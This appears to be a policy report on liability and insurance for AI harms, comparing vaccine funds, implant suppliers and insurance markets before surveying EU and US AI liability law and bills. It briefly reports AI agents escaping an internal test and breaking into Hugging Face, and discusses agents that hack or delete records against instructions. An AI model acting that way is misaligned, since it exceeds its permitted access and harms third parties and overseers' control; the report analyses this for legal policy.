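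The money comes from a tax on each dose, currently 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, so the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed at $2.25. The price still includes a contribution towards compensating injuries, but the manufacturer knows the amount in advance.

The tax gives manufacturers little reason to improve their products. Congress originally set it at $4.56 for the vaccine at the centre of the lawsuits and 29 cents for the polio vaccine, then introduced the flat rate in 1997. Even the original tax did not reward a company for making a safer version of the same vaccine than its rival. Michigan's old scheme for petrol stations similarly charged the same for a rusting tank as for a new one.

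Two justices dissented in *Bruesewitz* partly for this reason. They argued that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept improving their designs as science advanced. The majority relied on federal health agencies to do that. Vaccines also have to pass clinical trials and win government approval before they go on sale, which supporters of bills to shield AI developers from lawsuits leave out when they cite vaccines as a precedent.

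The fund has paid about $5.6 billion since 1988 and compensated 13,310 of the 26,670 petitions decided, according to HRSA (2026), the federal agency that runs it. The compensated petitions include settlements, so vaccines did not necessarily cause every injury counted. HRSA puts the rate at about one person compensated per million doses, though its totals for 2006 to 2024 give roughly two.

A second federal fund has paid a much smaller share of claims. It covers treatments used in public health emergencies, including the coronavirus vaccines, whose makers have even stronger protection from lawsuits. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the fund had decided 8,004 claims and paid 90, or about one in 89. The ordinary vaccine fund has paid about one in two. The difference partly reflects the kinds of claims people bring, but it also shows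 that victims may receive nothing when a fund replaces lawsuits.

A fund like this could suit frequent, recognisable injuries, such as those caused by an AI tool that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. It would be harder to use for rare, severe failures. Nobody could write a table in advance of the injuries from an AI-assisted blackout, and one disaster could cost more than the vaccine fund has ever paid out.

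### Medical implants

The chemical company DuPont was less directly involved in the products that led to lawsuits than pilots and vaccine makers were. It sold a polymer to Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, and each implant contained about five cents' worth. After the implants began to break up inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay.

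Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, recount that 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont over jaw implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $25,000 for each person who sued. Its total revenue from the implants was only a few thousand dollars.

No realistic price increase could have made selling materials to implant makers worthwhile. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers left the market after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In one survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers lost very little by leaving because medical implants accounted for a tiny part of their revenue.

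#### What happened to new implants

Galasso and Luo measured innovation by counting patents for medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They compared implants with devices used outside the body, leaving out jaw and breast implants so that the failure of those products would not drive the results. After 1990, implant patents were 36 per cent lower than the trend in other devices predicted. Applications to sell new high-risk implants fell by about half in the draft's preferred estimate. Patents for the polymers did not fall, because the suppliers still had many other customers.

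The loss of suppliers was most likely the main cause of the fall in patenting. Hospital records showed no clear fall in the use of implants, which suggests that patients had not lost confidence in them after the scandals. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could buy materials elsewhere but faced the same American liability law when they sold implants in the United States. This makes it less likely that the main cause was implant makers' fear of lawsuits against themselves.

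*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), the published version, reaches the same general conclusion. The draft values the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this figure does not fully subtract the injuries that having fewer new implants might have prevented. Vitek's jaw joint was itself an innovation that regulators cleared in 1983 and surgeons adopted enthusiastically before it began to fail.

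Lawsuits can have narrower effects. Galasso and Luo found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawsuits led device companies to introduce fewer new products of the kind involved, but did not reduce patenting or introductions of other kinds of devices. In earlier studies they review, greater liability was associated, on average, with more research and more patents, perhaps because firms looked for safer designs. The implant case was unusual because many products shared an input, so a lawsuit over a jaw joint could leave a heart valve maker without materials.

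#### The 1998 law

In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to bring suppliers back. The Act protects a company that sells raw materials or components for implants if it does not help design, test or produce the implant and its material is not dangerous or defective. A protected supplier can ask the court to dismiss it from a lawsuit early. By 2016, companies had used the Act in five cases and won all of them.

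Within four or five years of the law, implant patents had recovered to their earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence of the law's effect, because manufacturers had also found new materials and given suppliers better contracts and insurance. Patents did not then rise above the earlier level, so the decline seems to have been a loss, not just a delay.

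The Act took much less from victims than a general ban on lawsuits would have. DuPont had been winning under the existing law, so its main problem was the cost of proving it was not responsible. Patients could still sue the company that designed the implant, but Congress had created no fund to pay them if that company was bankrupt.

This exemption would not have protected a company like Allied Chemical, which arranged for a small firm to make its Kepone. Shielding every upstream company would encourage such arrangements. The 1998 law reduces that danger by making a supplier's liability depend on what it did, even if the final product's manufacturer cannot pay.

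### Is an AI model like the polymer?

A general-purpose AI model also goes into many products whose makers may be too small to pay for a serious accident. Its developer cannot know the details of every hospital, law firm or factory that uses it. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where large suppliers might withdraw from the riskiest uses, especially if start-ups account for much of the innovation.

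The comparison is strongest when the deployer makes a mistake that has little to do with the model. Suppose a clinic connects a model to its appointment system and accidentally gives it permission to delete patient records. The developer may have had no more control over that than DuPont had over the shape of a jaw implant. If every such case led to years of litigation against the developer, it might stop serving all clinics, including those that used the model safely.

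But an AI model, unlike a polymer, selects which records to delete. If it deleted records despite a clear instruction to leave them alone, the fault would be in the component itself, and even the 1998 law does not protect a supplier of defective components. The developer is also usually better placed than a small clinic to find such a fault. DuPont, by contrast, told its customers that the material was not made for medical use and that they would have to judge its safety themselves.

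Many developers also stay involved after the sale. They run the model on their own computers, can monitor some of its use, and may help a large customer adapt it. Under a rule like the 1998 one, that help could count as helping to design the final product. A badly drafted exemption might then encourage developers to know as little as possible about what their customers were doing. The law could avoid this by protecting only developers that had run specified tests and passed on what they knew about the model's weaknesses.

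Developers also have more to lose by leaving the market. DuPont could give up implants with little loss of revenue, while an AI company that stopped selling models would have no business left. It could still refuse to serve one small, risky field, such as medical devices. If it left because it could not make the model safe enough for operating theatres, liability would have worked as intended. But if it left because it could not afford to prove its innocence in every case, patients might lose a useful product without becoming any safer.

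The resemblance to implants is weaker still for the largest risks. A criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid may get it directly from the developer, with no deployer involved. The victims would then have no equivalent of Vitek to sue, and if the developer were exempt as a mere supplier, they could claim only from the criminal.

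## Car, workplace and cyber insurance: when premiums change behaviour

An insurer can spread a loss over many customers without preventing it. If 1,000 shopkeepers each pay $1,000 a year and one shop burns down, its owner gets $1 million to rebuild. To reduce losses, the insurer has to make its customers more careful than they would be without insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases in which insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates.

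The Michigan fuel-tank study could not test for this, because it compared private insurance with a flat-rate state fund and every station had to have some kind of cover. Studies of drivers and employers come closer to testing it. Cyber insurance, which covers companies against computer break-ins, has the further problem that one event can hit thousands of customers at once.

### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

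*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government. A regulator has to know which precautions work, check whether people take them, and choose the right penalty for those who don't. Insurers gather much of this information anyway to set prices and settle claims. They also lose money if they misjudge a risk, whereas officials' pay does not depend on their performance, as Ben-Shahar and Logue point out in a shorter version for the Cato Institute.

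Price is only one of the insurer's tools. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven, including refusing bad risks, writing contracts that leave part of the loss with the customer, giving safety advice, paying for research, and working with public regulators.

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard. But they think this mostly repairs some of the damage insurance does, and rarely makes risk lower than it would be without insurance. Critics cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, and insurers that encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid being sued.

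Suppose a jeweller installs a burglar alarm because her insurer offers a discount. Ben-Shahar and Logue could credit the insurer with the alarm, while Abraham and Schwarcz could reply that without insurance she would have bought the alarm and hired a guard as well. Settling the disagreement would require knowing what she would have done uninsured.

### Drivers who had to buy insurance

Compulsory car insurance leads some uninsured people to get cover, which makes it a useful test. In the United States, 22 states required it by 1975 and 45 by 1997. Cohen and Dehejia used this change to study traffic deaths in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003; published version 2004).

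They expected the laws to affect drivers differently. People who would have bought insurance anyway had no new reason to change how they drove. Those who bought it only because of the law had less to lose from an accident, so they might drive less carefully. Drivers who stayed uninsured were breaking the law, which gave them an extra reason to avoid accidents.

The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9 per cent. Their overall effect on deaths was unclear. The main estimate showed a small fall, while a comparison of the years around each law's adoption showed a rise, but either result could have been due to chance.

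Cohen and Dehejia then tried to isolate the effect of insurance itself by looking only at the changes in insurance that the new laws had caused. Comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers could mislead, because dangerous roads might also lead more people to buy insurance. Deaths rose by about 2 per cent for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. They attribute this to moral hazard. The result held when they controlled for alcohol consumption, average speed and miles driven. In the years close to each law's adoption, the effect was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

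An effect of this size is hard to believe. If 1 per cent of drivers buy insurance and were average before, they would have caused about 1 per cent of deaths. They would have to become three times as dangerous to raise the total by 2 per cent. Uninsured drivers may be worse than average, but even if these drivers had started out three times as dangerous as others, they would have to cause two-thirds more deaths after buying a policy. Many uninsured people also own little, so a lawsuit would not have been much of a threat to them.

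The two sets of results are also in tension. In its simplest form, the method divides a law's effect on deaths by its effect on the share of uninsured drivers. If the laws did not clearly increase deaths, it is puzzling that the people who bought insurance because of the laws seem to have caused so many more deaths. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful, which hid part of the increase, but by their own reasoning this should have reduced both estimates. The gap might arise because the two estimates cover different years, since the records of uninsured drivers begin in 1976 and the records of deaths in 1970.

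#### Limiting the right to sue

The evidence on no-fault laws is easier to accept. Under these laws, injured drivers claim from their own insurer, whoever caused the accident, and can sue the other driver only if their injuries or costs pass a threshold. Sixteen states had such laws by 1975.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether no-fault insurance increased traffic deaths. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so a rise in deaths could have come from either change. Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but kept the ordinary right to sue. They found that no-fault increased deaths by about 6 per cent, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 a year across the country. Deaths also tended to be higher where the threshold for suing was higher. The estimate was smaller, and no longer clearly different from zero, when they used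 only the years immediately around each change.

This effect is more plausible than the one for compulsory insurance because a no-fault law changes the position of almost every driver, while compulsory insurance affects only the few who buy a policy because they have to. It also suggests that liability can influence insured people, who may worry about a higher premium, a long lawsuit, or damages above their policy's limit.

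Neither result means that states should abolish compulsory insurance. Cohen and Dehejia stress that it helps victims collect compensation and that no-fault rules can save legal costs. But they point out that more insurance may not leave potential victims better off if it leads to more accidents and policies do not cover the full harm.

### Employers whose premiums follow their accidents

If a worker in the United States loses a finger in a machine, the employer's workers' compensation insurance pays, even if the employer was not careless. More generous benefits could make workers less careful or lead them to stay off work longer. They also increase the cost of each accident, which gives employers a stronger reason to prevent accidents if their premiums depend on their accident records.

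Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with federal data on deaths by occupation, and related the risk of death to the benefits available. The employers' incentive appeared to outweigh any moral hazard. They estimate that the death rate would have been more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. Their later chapter, *Social Insurance in Market Contexts* (1992), reaches the same general conclusion.

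Viscusi, in *Job Safety*, gives a figure of 27 per cent, which he says assumes that neither lawsuits nor higher wages would replace workers' compensation if it didn't exist. Injured workers would probably sue more often, and people would demand more pay for dangerous jobs. The estimate therefore compares workers' compensation with almost nothing, while the dispute over insurers is about what they add to liability.

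Workers' compensation also combines strict liability with insurance that covers it. An employer that paid every benefit itself, and could afford to, would have at least as strong a reason to prevent accidents as an insured one. Moore and Viscusi's result is good evidence that a premium can pass on the incentive liability creates, but weaker evidence that insurers make workplaces safer than liability alone would.

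Employers paid about $26 billion in workers' compensation premiums in 2001, according to Viscusi, roughly 175 times the $149 million in penalties that federal safety inspectors imposed in 2002. He also cites estimates that federal safety rules have cut injuries by 2 to 4 per cent at most. However, only the part of a company's premium that depends on its own accidents gives it a reason to become safer.

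#### Why the size of the employer matters

Large companies' premiums depend much more on their own claims than small companies' premiums do. Suppose a new machine guard costs $50,000 and prevents injuries that would lead to $80,000 in benefits. A large company whose premium reflects 90 per cent of its own claims would save $72,000 in premiums by installing the guard. A small company whose premium reflects 20 per cent would save only $16,000, so it would not install it. In *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, Ruser (1985) used this difference to predict that when benefits rise, injury rates should rise more, or fall less, in small firms than in large ones.

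Insurers have a good reason to treat small firms differently. At the end of the 1960s, about 3 per cent of American workers each year had an injury that kept them off work for at least a day, according to *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*. At that rate, a company with 10,000 workers would have about 300 such injuries a year, and chance would typically move the number by only 17 or so. If better training cut injuries by a fifth, the insurer would notice the fall to 240. The same improvement at a company with ten workers would reduce injuries from about one every three years to about one every four, and the insurer might need decades to tell whether the company had improved or just been lucky.

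Not all studies of experience rating, which ties a firm's premiums to its own record, find a benefit. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found no clear evidence that financial incentives reduce accidents. It notes that an earlier review, which relied on some studies it did not include, found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?* examined whether experience rating led Dutch employers to adapt jobs for sick workers on temporary contracts. It estimated an increase of about 6 percentage points, from an average of around 30 per cent, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

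Employers can also lower their premiums without preventing accidents. Insurers charge more for roofers than for office clerks, so a company can save money by reporting a roofer as a clerk. Makowsky and Bacon (2023), in *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, used federal accident investigations to identify workers who were doing tasks outside their official duties. These workers' extra pay for the risk of death was higher when the law made insurance more expensive. Makowsky and Bacon interpret this as evidence that evasion is widespread and that companies pay workers to do dangerous jobs they have not declared. Higher premiums can therefore lead employers to give insurers less accurate information.

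### Insuring companies against hackers

A cyber policy typically pays for restoring data, lost business and legal claims after a break-in. Before selling a company one, an insurer usually sends it a questionnaire. The insurer may ask whether employees need a second proof of identity to log in (such as a code on their phone), whether the company stores backups where an attacker can't reach them, and how quickly it installs security updates.

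The answers are an imperfect guide to risk. A company may truthfully say that it uses two-step login and still have one forgotten server that anyone with a stolen password can enter. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's claims may be little help in predicting next year's. The insurer can more easily base the price mainly on the company's industry and revenue, which affect the size of a claim and are simple to check. But then a company that improves its security saves little on its premium. An insurer that insisted on a long inspection might lose the customer to a rival with a shorter form.

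This changed somewhat after heavy losses from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Between about 2020 and 2022, many insurers raised their prices, offered less cover, and began to require particular protections, especially two-step login. A refusal to insure can matter more than a small discount, because a company may need cover to win contracts. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shauhin Talesh on how cyber insurers act as regulators in practice by turning disputed risks into conditions for cover.

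An insurer's condition does not necessarily reduce losses, however. Companies that read about ransomware every week also had their own reasons to improve their defences. Insurers' claims records can mislead too. If customers with two-step login make half as many claims, part of the difference may come from having more security staff and newer equipment. A stronger test would follow the same companies before and after their insurer required a protection, and compare them with similar companies whose insurer did not require it.

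Insurers may also reduce their own losses by increasing someone else's. Suppose a hospital could restore its files for $3 million or pay a ransom of $1 million. The insurer saves $2 million by paying the ransom, but the criminals can use the money to attack others. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that such payments fund more frequent and sophisticated attacks, which increase demand for insurance. It also suggests that insurers could profit by working together to keep risks high. A single insurer in a competitive market has little reason to raise risks, since it must pay for attacks on its current customers and would share any later rise in demand with its rivals. But even without colluding, insurers may fund further attacks by paying ransoms, because each payment can save them money.

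#### When one attack hits everyone

The NotPetya malware of 2017 showed many insurers that they might have to pay for computer attacks under policies written for other purposes, such as covering property damage. The industry calls this "silent cyber". Leung and colleagues recount that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, responded by requiring property reinsurance contracts to state explicitly by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses.

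Clearer wording shows insurers what they might owe, but it doesn't prevent attacks. If a contract excludes cyber losses, the customer bears them. The customer may then be more careful, or may simply be left with a loss it cannot pay.

Losses that hit many policyholders at once are hard to insure even when the policy wording is clear. Leung and colleagues list six conditions for a risk to be insurable, and one is that losses be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and rarely more than 130. But if the only danger is a flaw in a program that every company uses, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and $10 billion in the hundredth. The average yearly cost is $100 million in both cases, but only the first is easy to finance from premiums.

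The shared flaw also weakens the argument that insurance makes customers more careful. A discount for good security could encourage the 10,000 companies to keep better backups or avoid depending on one supplier, but only the program's maker could remove the flaw, and the maker's decisions would not affect the companies' individual premiums.

### Who is right about insurers?

The markets differ in the conditions that help an insurer reward care.

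| Customer | Claims from each customer | Can the insurer see the customer's care? | Can one event hit many customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Very few | Only a little | Rarely |
| Large employer | Many | Yes, largely through its injury record | Rarely |
| Small employer | Few | Only a little | Rarely |
| Company with cyber cover | Usually few | Partly, but threats change quickly | Yes |

Car insurers handle so many claims that they can estimate how dangerous young drivers or powerful cars are on average, but these averages don't show how carefully a particular person drives. Suppose a careful driver has a 5 per cent chance of an accident each year and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance. After three years, about 86 per cent of the careful drivers and 73 per cent of the careless ones would still have clean records, so a discount for a clean record would go to most of the careless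 drivers too.

A large employer has enough accidents that its insurer can judge its risk from its record, without watching every machine. This doesn't work for disasters. A chemical company may have hundreds of minor injuries a year and never have had an explosion, and a good record on cut fingers is little evidence that its storage tanks are safe. Anyone trying to insure the leading AI developers against catastrophes would face the same problem.

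Competition gives an insurer a reason to find out which customers are safer and offer them lower prices, as Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument requires, but it also lets customers leave an insurer that asks too much. In much of the United States, a shared rating organisation calculates how an employer's past claims affect its workers' compensation premium, so an employer cannot escape the effect of a bad record by changing insurer. Cyber insurers have no common measure of a company's security that is as well established.

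For the largest AI risks, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes removing this competition by having a single specialised insurer cover them, preferably a mutual like the nuclear industry's. Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI underwriting company, so he is not a neutral judge of insurance's benefits. But a mutual would address the fear that insurers might profit from keeping risk high, because its customers would own it.

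Abraham and Schwarcz's view is more convincing for ordinary drivers, small employers and probably most buyers of cyber insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue's view fits large employers better, although the workplace evidence shows more clearly that insurers pass on an incentive than that they create one. Insurers can do the most to improve safety when a customer is judgment-proof, provided they can tell when that customer has become safer.

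## Liability law for AI in Europe and the United States

Insurers charge AI developers only for claims that victims could win, so premiums depend on liability law. A new European Union directive lets people claim for injuries from defective software without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, victims mostly have to rely on state tort law, which courts have rarely applied to AI. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would change this.

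### Europe's new product rules

A 1985 directive made European manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, whether or not they were careless. Its replacement, the 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), ends a long dispute by defining software as a product, however the customer receives it. An AI developer therefore counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for its defects.

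Suppose a hospital uses a commercial AI model to calculate doses of a drug, and the model sets one patient's dose at ten times the right amount. The patient has to prove that she was injured, that the model was defective, and that the defect caused her injury. She does not have to prove that the developer tested too little. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts have to consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after release and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements.

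A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the product was probably sound when it went on sale. The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes this defence where the defect results from software the manufacturer still controls, including an update it sent out or its failure to send a safety update. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may therefore be responsible for defects that appear years after release. Claims usually expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or after 25 years for injuries slow to appear.

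Developers are likely to rely more on another defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Because the defence depends on what anyone could have known, a developer gains nothing by skipping a standard safety test. But researchers still cannot fully explain why large models behave as they do, so developers can argue that a particular failure was undiscoverable. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow this defence under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such exceptions.

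#### Help with proving a claim

The patient in the example has no access to the developer's test results. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the model was defective if the developer refuses, if the model did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the model obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

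A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proving the defect or its link to the injury would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it then has to produce evidence about its own model, which gives it a reason to keep good test records.

These changes make developers more likely to have to pay for harm. The new directive also no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect, as the 1985 law did. Germany had set its cap at €85 million. But the new directive does not require developers to hold insurance or assets, so a developer with too little money to cover its liability can still leave most of the harm from a disaster uncompensated.

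#### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only individuals, not companies, can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for work, purely financial losses, breaches of privacy, or discrimination.

If a defective AI system caused a blackout, the family of someone who died when a ventilator stopped could claim under the directive, but a supermarket chain that had to throw away its frozen food or a factory that lost a week's production could not. The businesses might have claims under contracts or other national laws, but those laws may require proof of carelessness. A developer's expected payment under the directive could therefore be far below the expected harm, even if every eligible victim won.

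Criminal misuse is harder to classify. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. But the victim must still show that the product was defective, and a model that helps a criminal write malicious code may be working as programmers expect. A court would have to decide how much protection against misuse the public is entitled to expect.

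The directive may also not cover accidents before release, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. A developer could try that defence if an agent escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

#### Making it national law

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, because a directive does not directly bind private companies. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would replace the country's product liability act and drop the €85 million cap.

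If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot apply the directive itself against a developer. A victim might then have to sue the state for failing to act. Even if every country acts on time, older products will remain under the old rules, so courts will apply two sets of rules for years.

### The AI Liability Directive

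In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have helped both companies and individuals bring claims, and could have applied to losses such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a firm had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output.

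The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Critics had argued that the new product rules and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, made another law unnecessary. But neither makes it easier for the supermarket chain in the blackout example to prove its claim, so businesses still have to rely on 27 national systems of fault law.

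### What an American victim has to prove

Accident law in the United States is mostly state law. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who must pay for damage by AI agents or how careful developers have to be. An agent's behaviour also depends on both its developer and its user, so each can blame the other.

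Courts in most states also reject negligence claims by strangers who lost only money. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a port, an injured dock worker might be able to sue the developer, but a haulage company that lost a week's business usually could not. The European directive has a similar gap for purely financial losses.

A victim can instead claim that the model was a defective product. American courts describe product liability as strict, but many states require a victim who blames a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. For an AI model, that might mean hiring experts to show that different training or a better filter would have prevented the harm without making the model useless. Proving this is much like proving that the developer was careless.

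It has also been unclear whether software is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over a teenager's suicide, the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. The court did not find a defect in that ruling, and as of December 2025 no court had decided liability in the chatbot lawsuits, according to Bexis (2025), who blogs about product liability.

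Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, is probably less of an obstacle. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, say it is generally accepted that the law does not protect companies whose own models produce the content. They add that one of the cases against AI companies has ended in a settlement. Developers pay when they settle, but other developers do not learn from the settlement what the law requires.

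### Bills that would increase liability

The proposals in the table differ most in how badly a company has to behave before it must pay.

| Proposal | When the company is liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligent design or warning, a broken express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Introduced in the US Senate, September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operator: knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developer: lacks reasonable safeguards when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack | Introduced in the US Senate by 1 October 2026 |
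| CLAIM Act | An AI agent causes harm; the draft makes it easier for third parties to sue the developer | House discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | In the largest disasters, only if the developer acted intentionally or recklessly, or did not publish the required reports | State bill, 2026 |
| California SB 813 | As introduced: ordinary state law, with a defence for certified developers | Signed after amendments |

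Only the AI LEAD Act, which senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced, has a clearly strict route to liability. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI systems to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. Three of the bill's four routes are negligent design, negligent failure to warn, and breach of an express warranty. The fourth, as Bexis explains, is strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. A victim who uses this route does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove the defect, without the help of the European presumptions.

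The bill applies to many companies besides the one that trained the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product, so a start-up that retrains a large company's model for hospitals could be a developer. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers may be liable if they misuse a system or modify it without permission, but they can ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent. This gives deployers a reason to avoid developers that could not pay, but it does not require any developer to hold more money.

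#### Agents that hack

Hawley's second bill, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, covers a narrower kind of harm. The AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to companies whose AI agents break into computers, but it would not help a patient who received the wrong dose.

When Hawley previewed the bill, he spoke of making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. As MeriTalk describes the announced bill, recklessness remains part of the test for operators, but the threshold is lower for developers, who would be liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

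The words "had reason to know" would give developers a reason to spend on verification. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing its agents for hacking ability. Under the announced wording, not testing would not protect it if an ordinary test would have revealed that ability. Deciding which safeguards are reasonable is harder, and courts would have to do it case by case.

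The bill also includes criminal penalties, and Murphy says it would threaten the heads of big AI companies with prison. Prison can deter an executive whose company could never pay for the damage. However, the law professor Paul Ohm, quoted in Roll Call, warned that hacking laws may be hard to use because they often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable instead.

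#### The House draft and other proposals

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as an attempt to clarify when developers are liable for harm their AI agents cause and to make it easier for third parties to sue. Making it easier to sue would help bystanders, who have no contract with the developer.

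A Republican proposal, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, would also let victims sue developers under strict liability, as well as for negligence or breach of warranty. Stone (2026) explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* that victims would not have to identify a better design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft would also cancel contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complains that frontier developers use such terms to push responsibility onto small companies that cannot test or repair the model.

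The institute has written two model bills. One would make developers strictly liable when their most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm. The other, for state legislatures, would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole amount from any one of the responsible companies. That would make it harder for a large developer to escape liability by handing its riskiest work to a firm with no money.

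None of these proposals has become federal law. Unpassed bills expire in January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes office. Democrats are preparing further legislation on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). But President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain.

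### Bills that would limit liability

Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on its safety, security and transparency.

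Under SB 3444, a careless developer could owe damages for injuring one patient but nothing for causing a blackout that killed hundreds. The bill would remove liability for the accidents in which developers already pay for the smallest share of the harm. The 1994 aircraft law preserved claims by people on the ground, but SB 3444 would bar claims by bystanders too.

Once a developer had met the condition that it publish reports, another $100 million of testing would save it nothing in damages, unless skipping that testing would have been reckless. A report might reveal weak testing, which could embarrass the developer into doing better, but this does not make up for the weak incentive from liability.

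As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have allowed private organisations approved by the state to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. Lawmakers changed the bill before the governor signed it, so the original version does not describe the protection available under current California law.

Requiring a certificate for a liability shield is better than requiring a published report if the certifier inspects the model and can refuse to certify it. But certifiers who compete for developers' fees have a reason to be lenient. Unlike insurers, they would lose no money by approving a dangerous model unless the law made them liable for bad certificates.

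Another federal bill, the RISE Act, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers make mistakes with an AI tool. The bill's text on Congress.wiki still allows claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation, and uses outside professional work. Doctors can often notice that a dose looks wrong, so there is a case for making them responsible for checking it. The argument fails for faults that only the developer could find, and it has little to do with catastrophes that involve no professional.

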